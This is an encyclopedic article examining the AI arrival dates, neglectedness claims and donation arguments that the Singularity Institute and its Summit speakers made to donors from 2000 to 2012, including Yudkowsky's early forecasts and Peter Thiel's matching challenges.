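# AI timeline claims in Singularity Institute fundraising and at the Singularity Summits, 2000 to 2012

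## The Singularity Institute, its Summits and the claims it made to donors

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American charity that raised money to make future smarter-than-human AI safe. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in July 2000, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. From 2006 to 2012 it also ran the Singularity Summit, an annual public conference where scientists, investors and futurists spoke about AI and other technologies. The Institute and its guests made claims in its donation drives and at the Summits about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive, how few people were preparing for it and how much good an early donation could do.

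### A small charity and its mission

The Institute originally planned to build an AI beyond the human level itself. In April 2001, Yudkowsky's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* announced that donations were now tax-deductible and gave the Institute's long-term purpose as "to directly implement the Singularity". The Institute planned to design and teach a "seed AI", a program able to understand and rewrite itself, which would grow into the first mind beyond the human level. Its tax filings stated the same aim: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

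That wording lasted until 2006. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology that Issa Rice began, records the later versions from the filings. From 2007 the Institute still aimed to develop a safe, self-modifying AI, but it also aimed to support new research and foster a research community. From 2010 its stated aims were to develop "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI and to raise humanity's chance of surviving future technology in general.

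The change made the appeals harder to judge. Donors in 2001 could ask each year about progress on the machine they were funding, but donors in 2010 were paying for a shift in the odds of survival, which nobody can observe. In notes of a February 2011 interview by Karnofsky (2011), a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, Institute staff still described their work as groundwork for a team that would one day build a safe AI, at a cost of perhaps several million dollars a year. Most of the money had gone to other work, though. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the leadership described the previous twelve years as largely "movement-building".

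Three people led the Institute through the Summit years. Tyler Emerson, executive director from March 2004 to early 2009, started the Summit and won the support of Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder. Michael Vassar became president in 2009. Luke Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and was executive director by November. The Institute was small, and Muehlhauser told supporters in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that its research team "took a hit" when he stopped being a researcher.

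Brandon Reinhart (2011), in *SIAI—An Examination*, went through the tax filings as a prospective donor and found that three people, including Thiel, had given $323,000 of the Institute's 2007 income. In early 2011 staff told Karnofsky that the Institute cost around $500,000 a year to run, and that Thiel had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 it took in over the previous year. Spending was somewhat higher according to ProPublica's digest of the filings, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which lists about $645,000 in 2010 (roughly $100,000 every eight weeks), $956,000 in 2011 and $1.31 million in 2012.

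### The drives and the Summits

Much of the Institute's public fundraising consisted of matching challenges, in which large donors promised to add a dollar for every dollar that others gave before a deadline, up to a cap. A match doubles a small donor's gift only if the large donor would not have given the full sum anyway.

Most of the targets were modest. Thiel's first match, in the winter of 2005 to 2006, was for $100,000. On 10 May 2007, Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) reported a $400,000 challenge, far more than any later target in the table below. Khan (2010) relayed a $100,000 appeal on its last day in *Singularity Institute Research Challenge*. Louie (2011) sought the same amount in *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*, and the target in *SI's Summer 2012 Matching Drive Ends July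 31st* (2012) was $150,000. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes* described a different kind of offer, made at a December 2010 event, in which Thiel's foundation promised to match each guest's gifts to eight organizations, including the Institute, up to $1,000 apiece.

The Summit brought the Institute an audience and well-known names. MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, a list of the talks by year, credits the Institute, Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with jointly founding the event. By 2011 the Institute was reporting about 1,000 attendees a year. Most of the speakers did not work for the Institute, so the forecasts they gave on stage were often their own rather than the Institute's, though listeners may not have distinguished the two.

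| Date | Drive or Summit | Place | Amount sought | Matching donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Dec 2005 to 19 Feb 2006 | Singularity Challenge | | $100,000 | Peter Thiel |
| 13 May 2006 | Summit | Stanford University | | |
| From 10 May 2007 | Matching Challenge | | $400,000 | Peter Thiel |
| 8–9 Sept 2007 | Summit | San Francisco | | |
| 25 Oct 2008 | Summit | San Jose | | |
| 3–4 Oct 2009 | Summit | New York | | |
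| To 28 Feb 2010 | Singularity Research Challenge | | $100,000 | Several donors |
| 14–15 Aug 2010 | Summit | San Francisco | | |
| Dec 2010 | Match for eight organizations | | Up to $1,000 per guest for each | Thiel Foundation |
| 21 Dec 2010 to 20 Jan 2011 | Tallinn–Evans Singularity Challenge | | $125,000 | Jaan Tallinn, Edwin Evans |
| 15–16 Oct 2011 | Summit | New York | | |
| End of 2011 | End-of-year fundraiser | | $100,000 | |
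| To 31 July 2012 | Summer matching drive | | $150,000 | |
| 13–14 Oct 2012 | Summit | San Francisco | | |

### The Singularity, the intelligence explosion and Friendly AI

The Institute defined "the Singularity" narrowly, as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence", in a definition quoted by Explaining the Future, a futurist's website. Others used the word differently, and any predicted date for the Singularity depends on which meaning is used.

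The Institute's own argument goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, whose 1965 paper on "ultraintelligent" machines Yudkowsky later took as his starting point. Designing AI takes intelligence, so once machines do it better than people, they can design better machines, which design better ones still, and capability may climb very fast. This process is called an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky (2007) compared it with a nuclear chain reaction. Whether it keeps going depends on *k*, the average number of further improvements of similar size that each improvement triggers. If *k* is below 1, the process dies out after about 1/(1 − *k*) improvements in total, or ten when *k* is 0.9. If *k* stays above 1, the process can continue until it meets a physical limit.

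Friendly AI was the Institute's name for a self-improving AI whose goals stay good for humanity as it changes. This is difficult because a program that rewrites itself might also rewrite or corrupt whatever made it benevolent. Staff told Karnofsky that the research question was how to build something that can keep changing its own source code while holding a constant overall goal.

Nothing in this argument gives a year. It concerns what happens after machines overtake human designers, and leaves open whether they do so in 2020 or 2120. Kurzweil argued from the calendar. He held that information technology improves along smooth exponential curves, and that one can extend those curves to see when machines will reach a given level. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) gives his two best-known results: by 2029 an AI able to do everything a human being can, and by 2045 a billionfold increase in human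 intelligence through merging with machines, which is the event he called the Singularity. (In 2010 Kurzweil rated his own past forecasts 86 percent accurate; some outside estimates were much lower.)

Yudkowsky found it "very annoying" when people mixed these ideas together. Their mild forms support one another, since technological advances help produce further advances and smarter minds would speed this up, but their strong forms conflict. Someone who extends today's computing trend to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes that the new minds won't change the pace of progress, while the intelligence explosion is the claim that they would. A person could still use Kurzweil's curves to guess when the explosion starts and Good's argument to guess what follows. But the date would then depend entirely on the curves, so a donor persuaded by Good would have no particular reason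 to believe in 2045.

### Timeline, neglectedness and marginal value

Appeals for money tended to combine three claims that need separate evidence. The first was about the timeline, or when human-level or smarter AI would arrive. The second was that the problem was neglected, meaning that it received little money and effort compared with its importance. The third was about marginal value, which is the good that the next dollar would do rather than the average good done by each dollar so far.

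In MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010), Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and one of the two matching donors, said, "This century we are going to cede that crown to machines." He also said he had found no organization on his side of the planet that took the problem as seriously as the Institute did. The Institute added that working on the problem "offers an extraordinary chance to make a difference", and addressed the appeal to people interested in "optimal philanthropy", its phrase for giving where a dollar has the highest expected benefit. Expected benefit is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In the simplest case, if a good outcome is worth *V* and a dollar raises its probability by Δ*p*, the dollar is worth Δ*p* × *V*. Tallinn's remarks bear on how large *V* is and how few others are working on the problem, but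 they don't establish how large Δ*p* is.

The Institute's claim that few others were working on AI risk is the easiest of these to check. Its *Strategic Plan* (2011) called it "currently the only organization dedicated to mitigating catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence". Whether that was accurate depends on how one reads "dedicated", because the same plan named the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, as a possible partner for workshops on AI. Still, the plan would not have led readers to think that many groups worked on the problem.

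A donation to a neglected field is more likely to do unusual good, because the easiest work is still undone. But the charity must also have what GiveWell calls room for more funding, meaning something useful it would do with extra money and could not do otherwise. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) mentions several requests from readers for a view on "the value of a donation" to the Institute. In February 2011, Karnofsky asked the Institute's staff whether substantially more money would mean more activity. They answered that they had no immediate plans for more funding, though their needs could change in a big way. The Tallinn–Evans drive had closed only weeks before. By August, the Institute's strategic plan listed uses for an extra $500,000 a year, including two more full-time researchers, a summer program for mathematics and computing prodigies, and prizes for solving open problems,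 so the Institute may have had room for more funding. The importance of AI risk was not enough to show this, and Karnofsky accepted that importance while doubting that the Institute's particular work would help.

The timeline is even less of a guide to what a donation achieves. In a hypothetical case, making AI safe takes forty years of research, and each stage depends on the last, so extra money later cannot speed it up. If AI arrives in 2050, a gift in 2010 that pays the first researcher may decide whether the work is finished in time, while the same gift in 2020 comes too late. The 2010 gift is very valuable even though AI is forty years away. If AI arrives in 2015 instead, that gift pays for only five years of the forty needed and achieves nothing.

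The urgency of a donation depends on the gap between the time left before AI arrives and the time needed to prepare. If preparation took five years and AI were due in 2050, a donor could safely wait until the 2040s. A commenter on the forum LessWrong raised this worry in the thread *How do I know that supporting SI doesn't end up merely funding a bunch of movement-building leading to no real progress?*, pointing out that a hundred years earlier it would have seemed too soon to fund work on AI risk at all. An appeal based on a date therefore also needs to include how long the research would take and whether it has to start now. These were harder to estimate than a date, and harder to explain on a donation page.

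### Urgency against credibility

A date still catches a donor's attention, but choosing one was awkward for the Institute. A near date makes an appeal urgent, but invites ridicule at once and refutation later. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge set out his idea of the Singularity in an essay that opens with the forecast that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist "within thirty years" (Vinge 1993), which anyone could check in 2023. A vague date can't be checked in this way, but it gives people little reason to act this month rather than next year.

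The Institute's fundraising texts mostly gave vague timelines for AI and created urgency by other means. The announcement of the $400,000 challenge, which Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* reprinted in part, placed powerful AI "in the coming decades" and in the next sentence called it an "urgent challenge". Emerson, in the press release *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, spoke of "a crucial window of opportunity" without saying when it would close. Deadlines for matched donations, such as 20 January, also added some urgency, because a donor told to expect smarter machines "this century" could otherwise put off giving for years.

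Vagueness also did not fully protect the Institute from mockery. The caricature that bothered Yudkowsky most in 2007 was of "crazy nerds" awaiting "some kind of unspecified huge nerd thing", a joke that depends on the word "unspecified". The Institute could not keep its distance from specific years either, because Kurzweil joined its board in 2007 and appeared at all seven Summits. People who saw its undated appeals were likely to see his dates, 2029 and 2045, as well.

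## Appeals before the Summits, 2000 to 2005

The Institute grew out of Yudkowsky's wish to make the Singularity happen sooner. In November 1996, when he was 17, he announced an essay called *Staring into the Singularity* on the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped to use technology to overcome human limits. The announcement, *Sites* (1996), included what he called an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Over the next five years he gave several dates for reaching it. Some were forecasts and others were goals, and readers could easily confuse the two.

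### The early dates

Yudkowsky kept revising the essay, and *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (2001) is dated 27 May 2001. Its opening, which Papworth copied onto a blog in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (2005), starts from the rule of thumb that computing speed doubles every two years. If AIs as capable as people took over the research, the first doubling would take them two years. The next would need the same amount of work, but the AIs would now run twice as fast and finish it in one year. Later doublings would take six months, then three, and so on. The intervals add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on), by which time computing speed would be infinite.

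Yudkowsky started by comparing computing speeds with an estimate of the brain's raw processing power, and concluded that "the numbers match in: 2021". He added, "But personally, I'd like to do it sooner." Even if the software were ready as soon as the hardware was, his arithmetic would put the Singularity in about 2025.

The dates in Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) were goals. In version 1.0.10, which he last changed on 25 April 2001, he wrote that the target date "should be set at 2010, with 2005 being preferable". This was his guess at the deadline for reaching the Singularity before more destructive technologies arrived, and "not the most likely date". He called the document an "interventionist timeline", meaning a description of how to change the future, and warned that nobody could count on finishing by 2005 or on having until 2020.

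In March 1999 Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that the "most realistic estimate" for a seed AI outgrowing humanity was 2020 and the most optimistic was 2006. Den Otter's (1999) reply, *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, preserves these figures. By October 2000 the new Institute's website gave a much nearer date, saying that its AI would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". Garfinkel (2022) quotes this passage as a failed prediction in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*. The Institute called the date a guess that was "heavily contingent on funding levels".

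In about a year and a half, the central estimate had moved at least ten years earlier. In his notes to *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky attributed the change to a better understanding of seed AI, which might take fewer resources than he had thought. He cited a design document for this, not a working program. He later explained that his real guess had been around 2008 to 2015, which he had widened in both directions until dates outside the range seemed unlikely.

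The website's remark about funding turned the forecast into an appeal, because it meant that donations could bring the date forward. In 2001 Yudkowsky said he thought that a hundred million dollars a year would give him a reasonable chance of a Singularity in 2005, while the Institute "would like to finish up in 2008 or so".

Some of Yudkowsky's readers thought that the dates did harm. Andrew Lias (2000), in *Re: Eliezer S. Yudkowsky' whopper*, agreed that an explosion of intelligence was becoming possible, but complained that believers in strong AI had "repeatedly embarrassed" themselves with overconfident estimates, so that many outsiders saw the whole venture as a joke. He wrote that it might happen by 2020, in 2520, or tomorrow if some obscure line of research succeeded. This objection leaves the case for preparing intact, but it removes any reason to believe the website's dates of 2008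 or 2010.

Yudkowsky disowned the dates along with nearly everything else he wrote in those years. In a note in the April 2001 version of the *Plan*, he already called much of it obsolete, though only because the job now looked easier. He later declared everything dated 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete" on a page of his personal website that seems to date from about 2006, since it mentions a book due out late that year. In a much later remark, which a user quoted in the LessWrong thread *what does eliezer yudkowsky think of the meaning of life now*, he put the cutoff at around 2003 and said that before then he had been "young enough to proclaim AI timelines". Garfinkel is not satisfied by this, pointing out that when Yudkowsky wrote at length about his early errors, he mostly explained why he had been slow to see the danger of AI and did not examine the forecasts.

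### The argument for hurrying

The early case for funding the Institute started from the danger of nanotechnology, by which Yudkowsky meant machines that build things atom by atom. He feared that somebody would use them as weapons and kill everyone. In 1999 he guessed that the technology would arrive "no later than 2010". In *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)* (1999) he expected nearly everything described by Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized the idea, to follow within a year of the first assembler, a machine able to put molecules together to order. That would leave almost no time to build defenses.

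In March 1999 he estimated that a war fought with nanotechnology would come before 2015, and in 2003 at the earliest. He gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". By these estimates the weapons would arrive at least five years before the seed AI he expected in 2020, so speeding up AI by a few months would not be enough. The *Plan*'s target of 2010 makes sense as an attempt to build AI before the weapons, although he expected the weapons to come first.

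den Otter replied that Yudkowsky overestimated nanotechnology, which was "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", and underestimated the threat from minds far beyond human ones. Another member of the list, Lyle Burkhead, compared the whole discussion to Scientology. Yudkowsky (1999), in the same thread, answered that no "mysterious protective field" guards humanity against its own mistakes. If a 1 percent chance of destruction was obviously possible, he asked, why not 70 or 95 percent? But a high figure needs evidence of its own, and the absence of a protective field is equally compatible with 1 percent. The year 2010 then passed without the technology he had feared.

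He also made an argument that did not need a date. In a passage that Garfinkel reproduces, he wrote that civilization would keep changing until it either created superintelligence or destroyed itself, because only those two outcomes are stable. If so, every year of delay is another year in which destruction might come first. This gives some reason to go faster, but the strength of that reason depends on the risk per year, and to estimate that risk he again had to estimate when the weapons would arrive.

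The next step in the argument was that a superhuman AI would remove the danger. Brian Atkins, the co-founder who was paying many of the Institute's bills, presented this to the list in August 2000 as a choice for donors. *Re: Ebola* (Lorrey, 2000) quotes his proposal to "jump past the nanotech stage directly to superhuman intelligence" and his call to "vote with your donation dollars". Yudkowsky quickly added that the Institute had not yet registered in Georgia and could not legally solicit donations. Atkins admitted that he also gave to Foresight, an organization concerned with nanotechnology, and was perhaps hedging.

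Den Otter had called the plan to build a superintelligence and hope for its goodwill "reckless to the point of being suicidal". Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: IA vs. AI was: longevity vs singularity*, replied that he had used almost the same words about slowing the Singularity down. In the same thread, den Otter (1999) granted that both courses were extremely risky but thought causing a Singularity was the worse one, and compared it to using a nuclear weapon against a riot. He wanted people to upload themselves, or copy their minds into computers, so that the first superhuman minds would be human ones. Yudkowsky thought this would take until about 2040, which he considered far too late.

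Yudkowsky later wrote that he had been wrong about this step. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalled accepting that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity while still believing that the Singularity could not go wrong, because it would be "too smart to be corrupted". But if a superintelligence can be hostile, building one sooner is good only if its makers know how to prevent hostility.

Donors also had to believe that their money would speed things up. Yudkowsky told the list in March 1999 that reaching the Singularity took time, brains and money, and that money was the scarcest. At first he thought a small team could not do it alone. The *Plan* called for an open-source AI architecture that volunteers anywhere could improve, and then an industry built around it, with AI tools for programmers as the first product. The Institute would start with one or two full-time developers and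 grow to a couple of dozen people once it had a major sponsor. By April 2001 he had dropped the volunteers and the industry in favor of a private research team.

This made the Institute look like a far better bargain, since a few paid staff might now do the work of an industry. It also made the case depend on his new design. Garfinkel, who admits that he has not read all the technical papers closely, knows of no promising later work that builds on them. In December 2004 Yudkowsky stated that nobody can say how hard a problem is without knowing exactly how to solve it, a rule that counts against his own early estimates.

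If one accepts all of this, a donation has enormous value. Suppose nanotechnology had a 1 percent chance each year of killing all six billion people alive in 2000, and a Friendly AI would end that danger. Bringing the AI forward by a year would then save 60 million lives on average, and bringing it forward by a day about 164,000. If a million dollars bought one day, each life saved would cost about six dollars. Yudkowsky thought the odds were far worse than 1 percent a year, so on his view the cost would have been even lower.

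The figures here are hypothetical, but they show two weaknesses in the argument. Nobody had any evidence that a million dollars would bring the AI even an hour sooner. Haste could also make the AI more likely to turn out hostile. With a 1 percent yearly risk from nanotechnology, finishing a year early is worthwhile only if hurrying adds less than one percentage point to the chance that the AI kills everyone. Den Otter would have said that it added much more.

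### The fellowship appeal of November 2002

The most specific request of these years was for Yudkowsky's living costs. In November 2002 Brian Atkins announced that he and Sabine Atkins could no longer support the Institute because of "a long series of personal financial issues". He stressed that they still believed in it, and they stayed on the board. Their money had paid for Yudkowsky's research fellowship, so in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, Yudkowsky (2002) asked the Institute's supporters to help him find somebody else to fund it.

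The fellowship had paid $24,000 a year, and the Atkinses had given him rent-free housing. He estimated that replacing both would take about $32,000. He could survive on $24,000, but probably couldn't go to conferences. An earlier donor had covered four months, starting in November. After that he would live on his savings until they reached "a danger point", then look for a job that left him enough energy to do some of the work. He said he would consider that a failure, because nobody could realistically do the work part-time.

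He did not expect much from large foundations. He thought their fields of interest were too narrow for "maverick, category-defying, ultraleveraged projects", their funding cycles would keep him waiting for months, and their committee members were "afraid of looking foolish to each other". Instead, he asked for the names of individuals above all, and of small foundations whose founders could decide quickly on their own. In the *Plan* he had thought that private foundations might be the best source of early money, so two years of running the Institute had apparently changed his mind.

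Yudkowsky's claim about value rests mostly on the word "ultraleveraged", which implies that a very small sum can have a very large effect, but he gave no estimate of that effect. His remark about foolish committees also allows a less flattering reading. A foundation might turn down a researcher with no degree and few publications because it could not judge the quality of his work, rather than because it lacked courage.

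The appeal was much stronger on what would happen without the money. A donor knew who would receive the salary, roughly when it would run out and what he would do then. Few of the Institute's later appeals were as easy to check. The tax filings that Reinhart examined record grants to Yudkowsky for AI work in 2002, 2003 and 2004. Neither the filings nor the appeal could show whether the work was valuable. Yudkowsky listed two areas of progress, "building a Singularity movement" and developing as much Friendly AI theory as possible in advance.

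He gave no date for AI in the message. The closest he came was a reference to "humanity's continuing acceleration toward the Singularity". Two years earlier, the Institute's website had given a date of 2008 or 2010, and readers who remembered that would have understood the request as extremely urgent. Other readers would have seen no deadline except the point at which his savings would run out.

### The bulletin of May 2004

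By the spring of 2004 the Institute had an executive director and was asking for money more methodically. In *The SIAI Voice*, the Institute's first bulletin, Emerson (2004) presented a "$10,000 Challenge Grant Challenge". The Institute was still looking for large donors to match other people's gifts, and the 90-day drive would begin only once it had found them. One supporter, Jason Joachim, had pledged $2,000. With a full match the drive could raise $20,000. All of it would go toward what Emerson called a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky, the Institute's one research fellow, whose pay it was still trying to secure eighteen months after the Atkinses withdrew.

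The bulletin's donor list shows how few people the Institute depended on. Edwin Evans gave $7,000 of the roughly $9,200 donated in March and April. He was later one of the two matching donors in the much larger drive of 2010. Mikko Rauhala gave $1,200, five people gave a combined $280 a month, and two others gave $200 each. Emerson urged everyone who agreed with the Institute in principle to give regularly, "whether it is $10 or $1,000", and linked to a page on why small donations mattered.

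In an FAQ section, the Institute explained why it worked on AI rather than on other routes to greater intelligence, such as connecting brains to computers. It guessed that AI would come before brain-computer interfaces, and said that AI was also easier to speed up, cheaper to start on and more useful along the way. It concluded that "to accelerate the singularity, one should accelerate the development of Artificial Intelligence", and that to protect the Singularity, one should protect AI by making it Friendly.

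Those two aims can conflict. Someone who publishes a powerful new AI technique brings the Singularity closer whether or not anyone knows how to make the result safe. The Institute put safety first in its own project, with a policy of not starting to build anything that might threaten humanity's existence "until it has been proven" that the outcome would be good for everyone. The policy did not bind other AI developers, and the bulletin's readers might reasonably have asked why the Institute still wanted to speed up the field in general. The bulletin no longer mentioned nanotechnology, which had been the original reason for haste.

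The most striking claim was in an update on the AI project. The Institute meant to produce "the world's first artificial general intelligence", an AI able to think across all subjects as people do. According to the bulletin, the theoretical framework for this was "close to completion", though much work remained on the theory of Friendliness. The team had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky, and was looking for more.

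Donors had no good way to test that statement. The framework extended *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a book chapter Yudkowsky wrote in 2002, and the fuller version was not online. He later wrote on his website that he no longer considered the chapter's theory useful for building an AI from scratch. If the design had been nearly finished in 2004, the remaining obstacle would have been the safety theory, and paying the one person working on it would have been extremely valuable. The design did not lead to such an AI, so the statement made the donation look more valuable than it was.

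Like the 2002 appeal, the bulletin gave no year for AI's arrival. Emerson called only one project urgent, a website about Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which volunteers had to finish before the film *I, Robot* opened in July.

### Credentials

Another appeal, "Donate Today and Tomorrow", went out in October 2004 on SL4, a mailing list about the Singularity. It led to a discussion of whether Yudkowsky could support his research through the ordinary academic route. One member, Robin Lee Powell, thought this wouldn't work because Yudkowsky had no doctorate.

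Medina (2004), in *Re: SIAI: Donate Today and Tomorrow*, disagreed. He argued that a missing degree need not count against an author, since many respected journals review papers without knowing who wrote them. Good research mattered more than a title even for university posts, he wrote, citing the physicist Freeman Dyson, who never took a Ph.D. If not having a doctorate did become a problem, Yudkowsky could simply get one, because doctoral students receive stipends, some countries require no coursework, and a few universities award the degree for work already published.

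Medina meant this as friendly advice, but it weakens the financial appeal. If a university would have paid Yudkowsky a stipend for much the same research, a gift to the Institute paid only for the difference between working there and working at a university. University supervisors might have steered him toward safer subjects, and writing papers would have taken time. But reviewed papers would have given outsiders, including the cautious foundation committees of 2002, some means of judging a design that the Institute described as nearly complete.

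### A different race

By the end of 2004 Yudkowsky was worried about a different competitor, a rival AI developer. In December Justin Corwin, a member of SL4, posted an essay on how to describe the economic value of AI to investors. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that Corwin had left out the only thing that mattered: someone had to build a Friendly AI before someone else "hacks together a self-improving thing that goes FOOM", his word for an intelligence explosion. He wrote that hacking one together was not easy, but was easier than building a Friendly AI.

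He used to think that he could "throw cool-seeming algorithms at the problem" and see what worked. He had since decided that a Friendly AI could use only methods its makers fully understood, within a complete theory. A careless team could skip all of that, he said, so it would start with an advantage.

This also changed how the Institute saw faster computers. *Staring into the Singularity* had described the doubling of computer speed as progress toward humanity's goal. In May 2004 the Institute's bulletin announced a page explaining "Why Moore's Law is no friend to Friendly AI research". Moore's law is the trend for the number of components on a chip to double about every two years, which for decades made computing steadily cheaper. Cheaper computing helps people who build by trial and error, because they can run more trials and use cruder methods. It helps much less with proving that a design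 is safe. On this view, each new generation of chips shortens the time available to work out the theory, even without new ideas about AI.

The effect of faster chips on how long safety researchers have depends on whether hardware is what holds AI back. By 2010 the Institute was arguing, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, that AI was "primarily a software problem" that would need new insight and that Moore's law would not solve. It could still hold that faster chips increased the danger. But if insight is the main obstacle, a chart of computing speeds is a poor guide to how much time the researchers have.

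In the same December post, Yudkowsky scorned shaping claims to suit investors. He told Corwin that phrases like "most likely" help to "maintain the image of your rationality" when the writer doesn't doubt the claim. He thought academics used up a limited supply of daring on suggesting human-level AI within thirty years, and had none left for superhuman AI within twenty or self-improving AI within ten. He offered these as examples of thoughts people avoid, not as forecasts, but he was willing to discuss such dates among friends when the Institute's appeals gave none. Earlier, in the *Plan*, he had allowed that introductory pages might tone down the Singularity to avoid frightening people, but he saw no point in doing so on the advanced websites.

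He also gave Corwin a warning that applies to any charity, including his own. He wrote that people who want funding argue that their effort is the best available, but that "being the best counts for absolutely nothing" if the best effort isn't good enough.

Unlike the old argument, the new one also depended on when AI would arrive. When the aim was to hasten a Friendly AI, each day gained did roughly the same good whether the AI was due in 2010 or 2040. But if the Institute had to finish a theory before a careless rival finished a machine, the value of a gift depended on how soon the rival would finish, and the 2002 and 2004 appeals gave donors no indication of that.

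## Peter Thiel's matching challenges of 2006 and 2007

Emerson spent the spring of 2004 looking for large donors to match other people's gifts. From July to October 2004 the Institute ran a Fellowship Challenge Grant, apparently the drive he had been planning in May, and raised $35,000, according to *Singularity Institute* (2011), a copy of Wikipedia's article on the charity. In February 2005 the Institute moved from Atlanta to Silicon Valley, where many more rich people lived. By December it had the backing of a very large donor, Thiel, who now ran the hedge fund Clarium Capital.

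### The Singularity Challenge

Thiel's first match ran from 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006, with a cap of $100,000. Other donors gave the full $100,000, so the Institute received $200,000 in total. Gifts from the other donors averaged about $1,600 a day, compared with average donations of about $150 a day in March and April 2004.

Some of this growth would probably have come without Thiel, since the drive ran over the new year, when Americans do much of their giving. His name may have helped as much as his money. He joined the Institute's board of advisers on 13 February 2006, six days before the deadline. That spring the life-extension blog Fight Aging!, in *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, said the Institute had changed under Emerson from a "force-of-will personal venture" into a professional group, and stressed the prestige of having Thiel as adviser and patron.

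The Institute said it would spend the money on more full-time staff, another full-time research fellowship and the first Summit, at Stanford. Donors could check most of this within a year. The Summit took place in May. Reinhart's *SIAI* found that officers' pay jumped in 2006, when donations also began to climb.

Thiel's gift to the Institute was small by his standards. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Entrepreneur Gives $3.5-Million for Anti-Aging Research* (2006) reports that in September 2006 he promised the Methuselah Foundation $3.5 million for research on postponing aging, 35 times what he had just given the Institute. His backing is therefore weak evidence that he thought AI was the best use of his money.

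### The $400,000 challenge

The second drive began on 10 May 2007. The text that Fight Aging! reprinted includes a statement from a matching donor, evidently Thiel, who pledged $200,000. He offered another $50,000 "if half of the challenge is matched in the first 45 days", a period that ended on 24 June.

The figures given for the two drives probably measure different things. The $100,000 of 2006 was the most that Thiel would match, while the $400,000 of 2007 seems to combine his $200,000 with $200,000 from other donors. If so, the combined goal doubled from $200,000 in 2006 to $400,000 in 2007. But the Institute also thanked its "matching fund donors" in the plural. If others had put up matching money too, the $400,000 may have been the match alone.

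On the simpler reading of the bonus, Thiel would owe $99,000 if other donors gave $99,000 by 24 June, but $150,000 if they gave $100,000. The last $1,000 would therefore bring in $51,000 from him, while a gift that left the total short of the threshold would bring in only the ordinary match. Donors in the first week could not know which effect their gifts would have.

The amount the 2007 drive raised is uncertain. Years later, one LessWrong commenter remembered that it had not reached half its goal by the deadline, and another remembered a total of about $270,000. The two recollections agree that it fell short. The chronology in Timelines records the success of the 2006 drive and has no entry for the 2007 one, though its coverage of 2007 is thin in general.

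In the tax filings, Reinhart found three large gifts for 2007: $125,000 from Thiel, $123,000 from Robert Zahra and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. If Thiel's whole gift was his side of the match, others gave $125,000 in matched donations and the drive brought in about $250,000, which is close to the larger recollection and well past halfway. This also suggests that the Institute missed the bonus, because earning it would have cost Thiel at least $150,000.

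But the other two gifts, from Zahra and Cartmell, totaled $198,000, enough to almost fill the public's half of the challenge and oblige Thiel to pay far more than he did. Perhaps they were matching donors themselves or gave outside the drive, or perhaps Thiel paid part of his share in 2008. The filings don't show which gifts belonged to the challenge, so $250,000 to $270,000 is only a reasonable guess.

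The commenter who remembered the poorer result also guessed that it had discouraged Thiel from giving more. If so, the effect didn't last, because by the time Institute staff spoke to Karnofsky in 2011, Thiel was giving twice as much a year as he had in 2007.

### What the Institute claimed in 2007

The announcement began, "In the coming decades, humanity will likely create a powerful artificial intelligence." This was a large and sensible retreat from the date of 2008 or 2010 that the Institute had guessed on its website seven years earlier.

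The wording also made the forecast very hard to prove wrong. "Decades" sets no end date, and if a skeptic allowed fifty years and waited until 2057, the Institute could still answer that it had only said "likely". "Powerful" is looser than the Institute's usual phrase, "smarter-than-human", so a machine well short of human ability might satisfy it. Although the forecast could come true early, it could hardly fail within the working lives of the people who made it. To make it testable, the Institute would have needed to give a probability, a year and some description of what the machine must be able to do, such as a 70 percent chance by 2040 of a program that can do any office job.

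The next sentence called AI an "urgent challenge". Something decades away can be urgent if preparing for it takes long enough, but the Institute did not say how long the preparation would take. The Boing Boing notice, which Emerson seems to have written, described the work as a "long-term research program". A donor who read both phrases could infer either that the research had to start soon or that a few months' delay would make no difference to such a long program.

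The appeal was similarly ambiguous about who would build the AI. In 2004 the Institute had meant to build the world's first artificial general intelligence itself. Now "humanity" would create it and the Institute would "confront" the result, which sounds like monitoring other people's work. But according to the notice on Boing Boing, the money was for developing "safe, stable self-improving systems", so the Institute evidently still hoped to build something. The appeal could attract people who wanted the Institute to do either.

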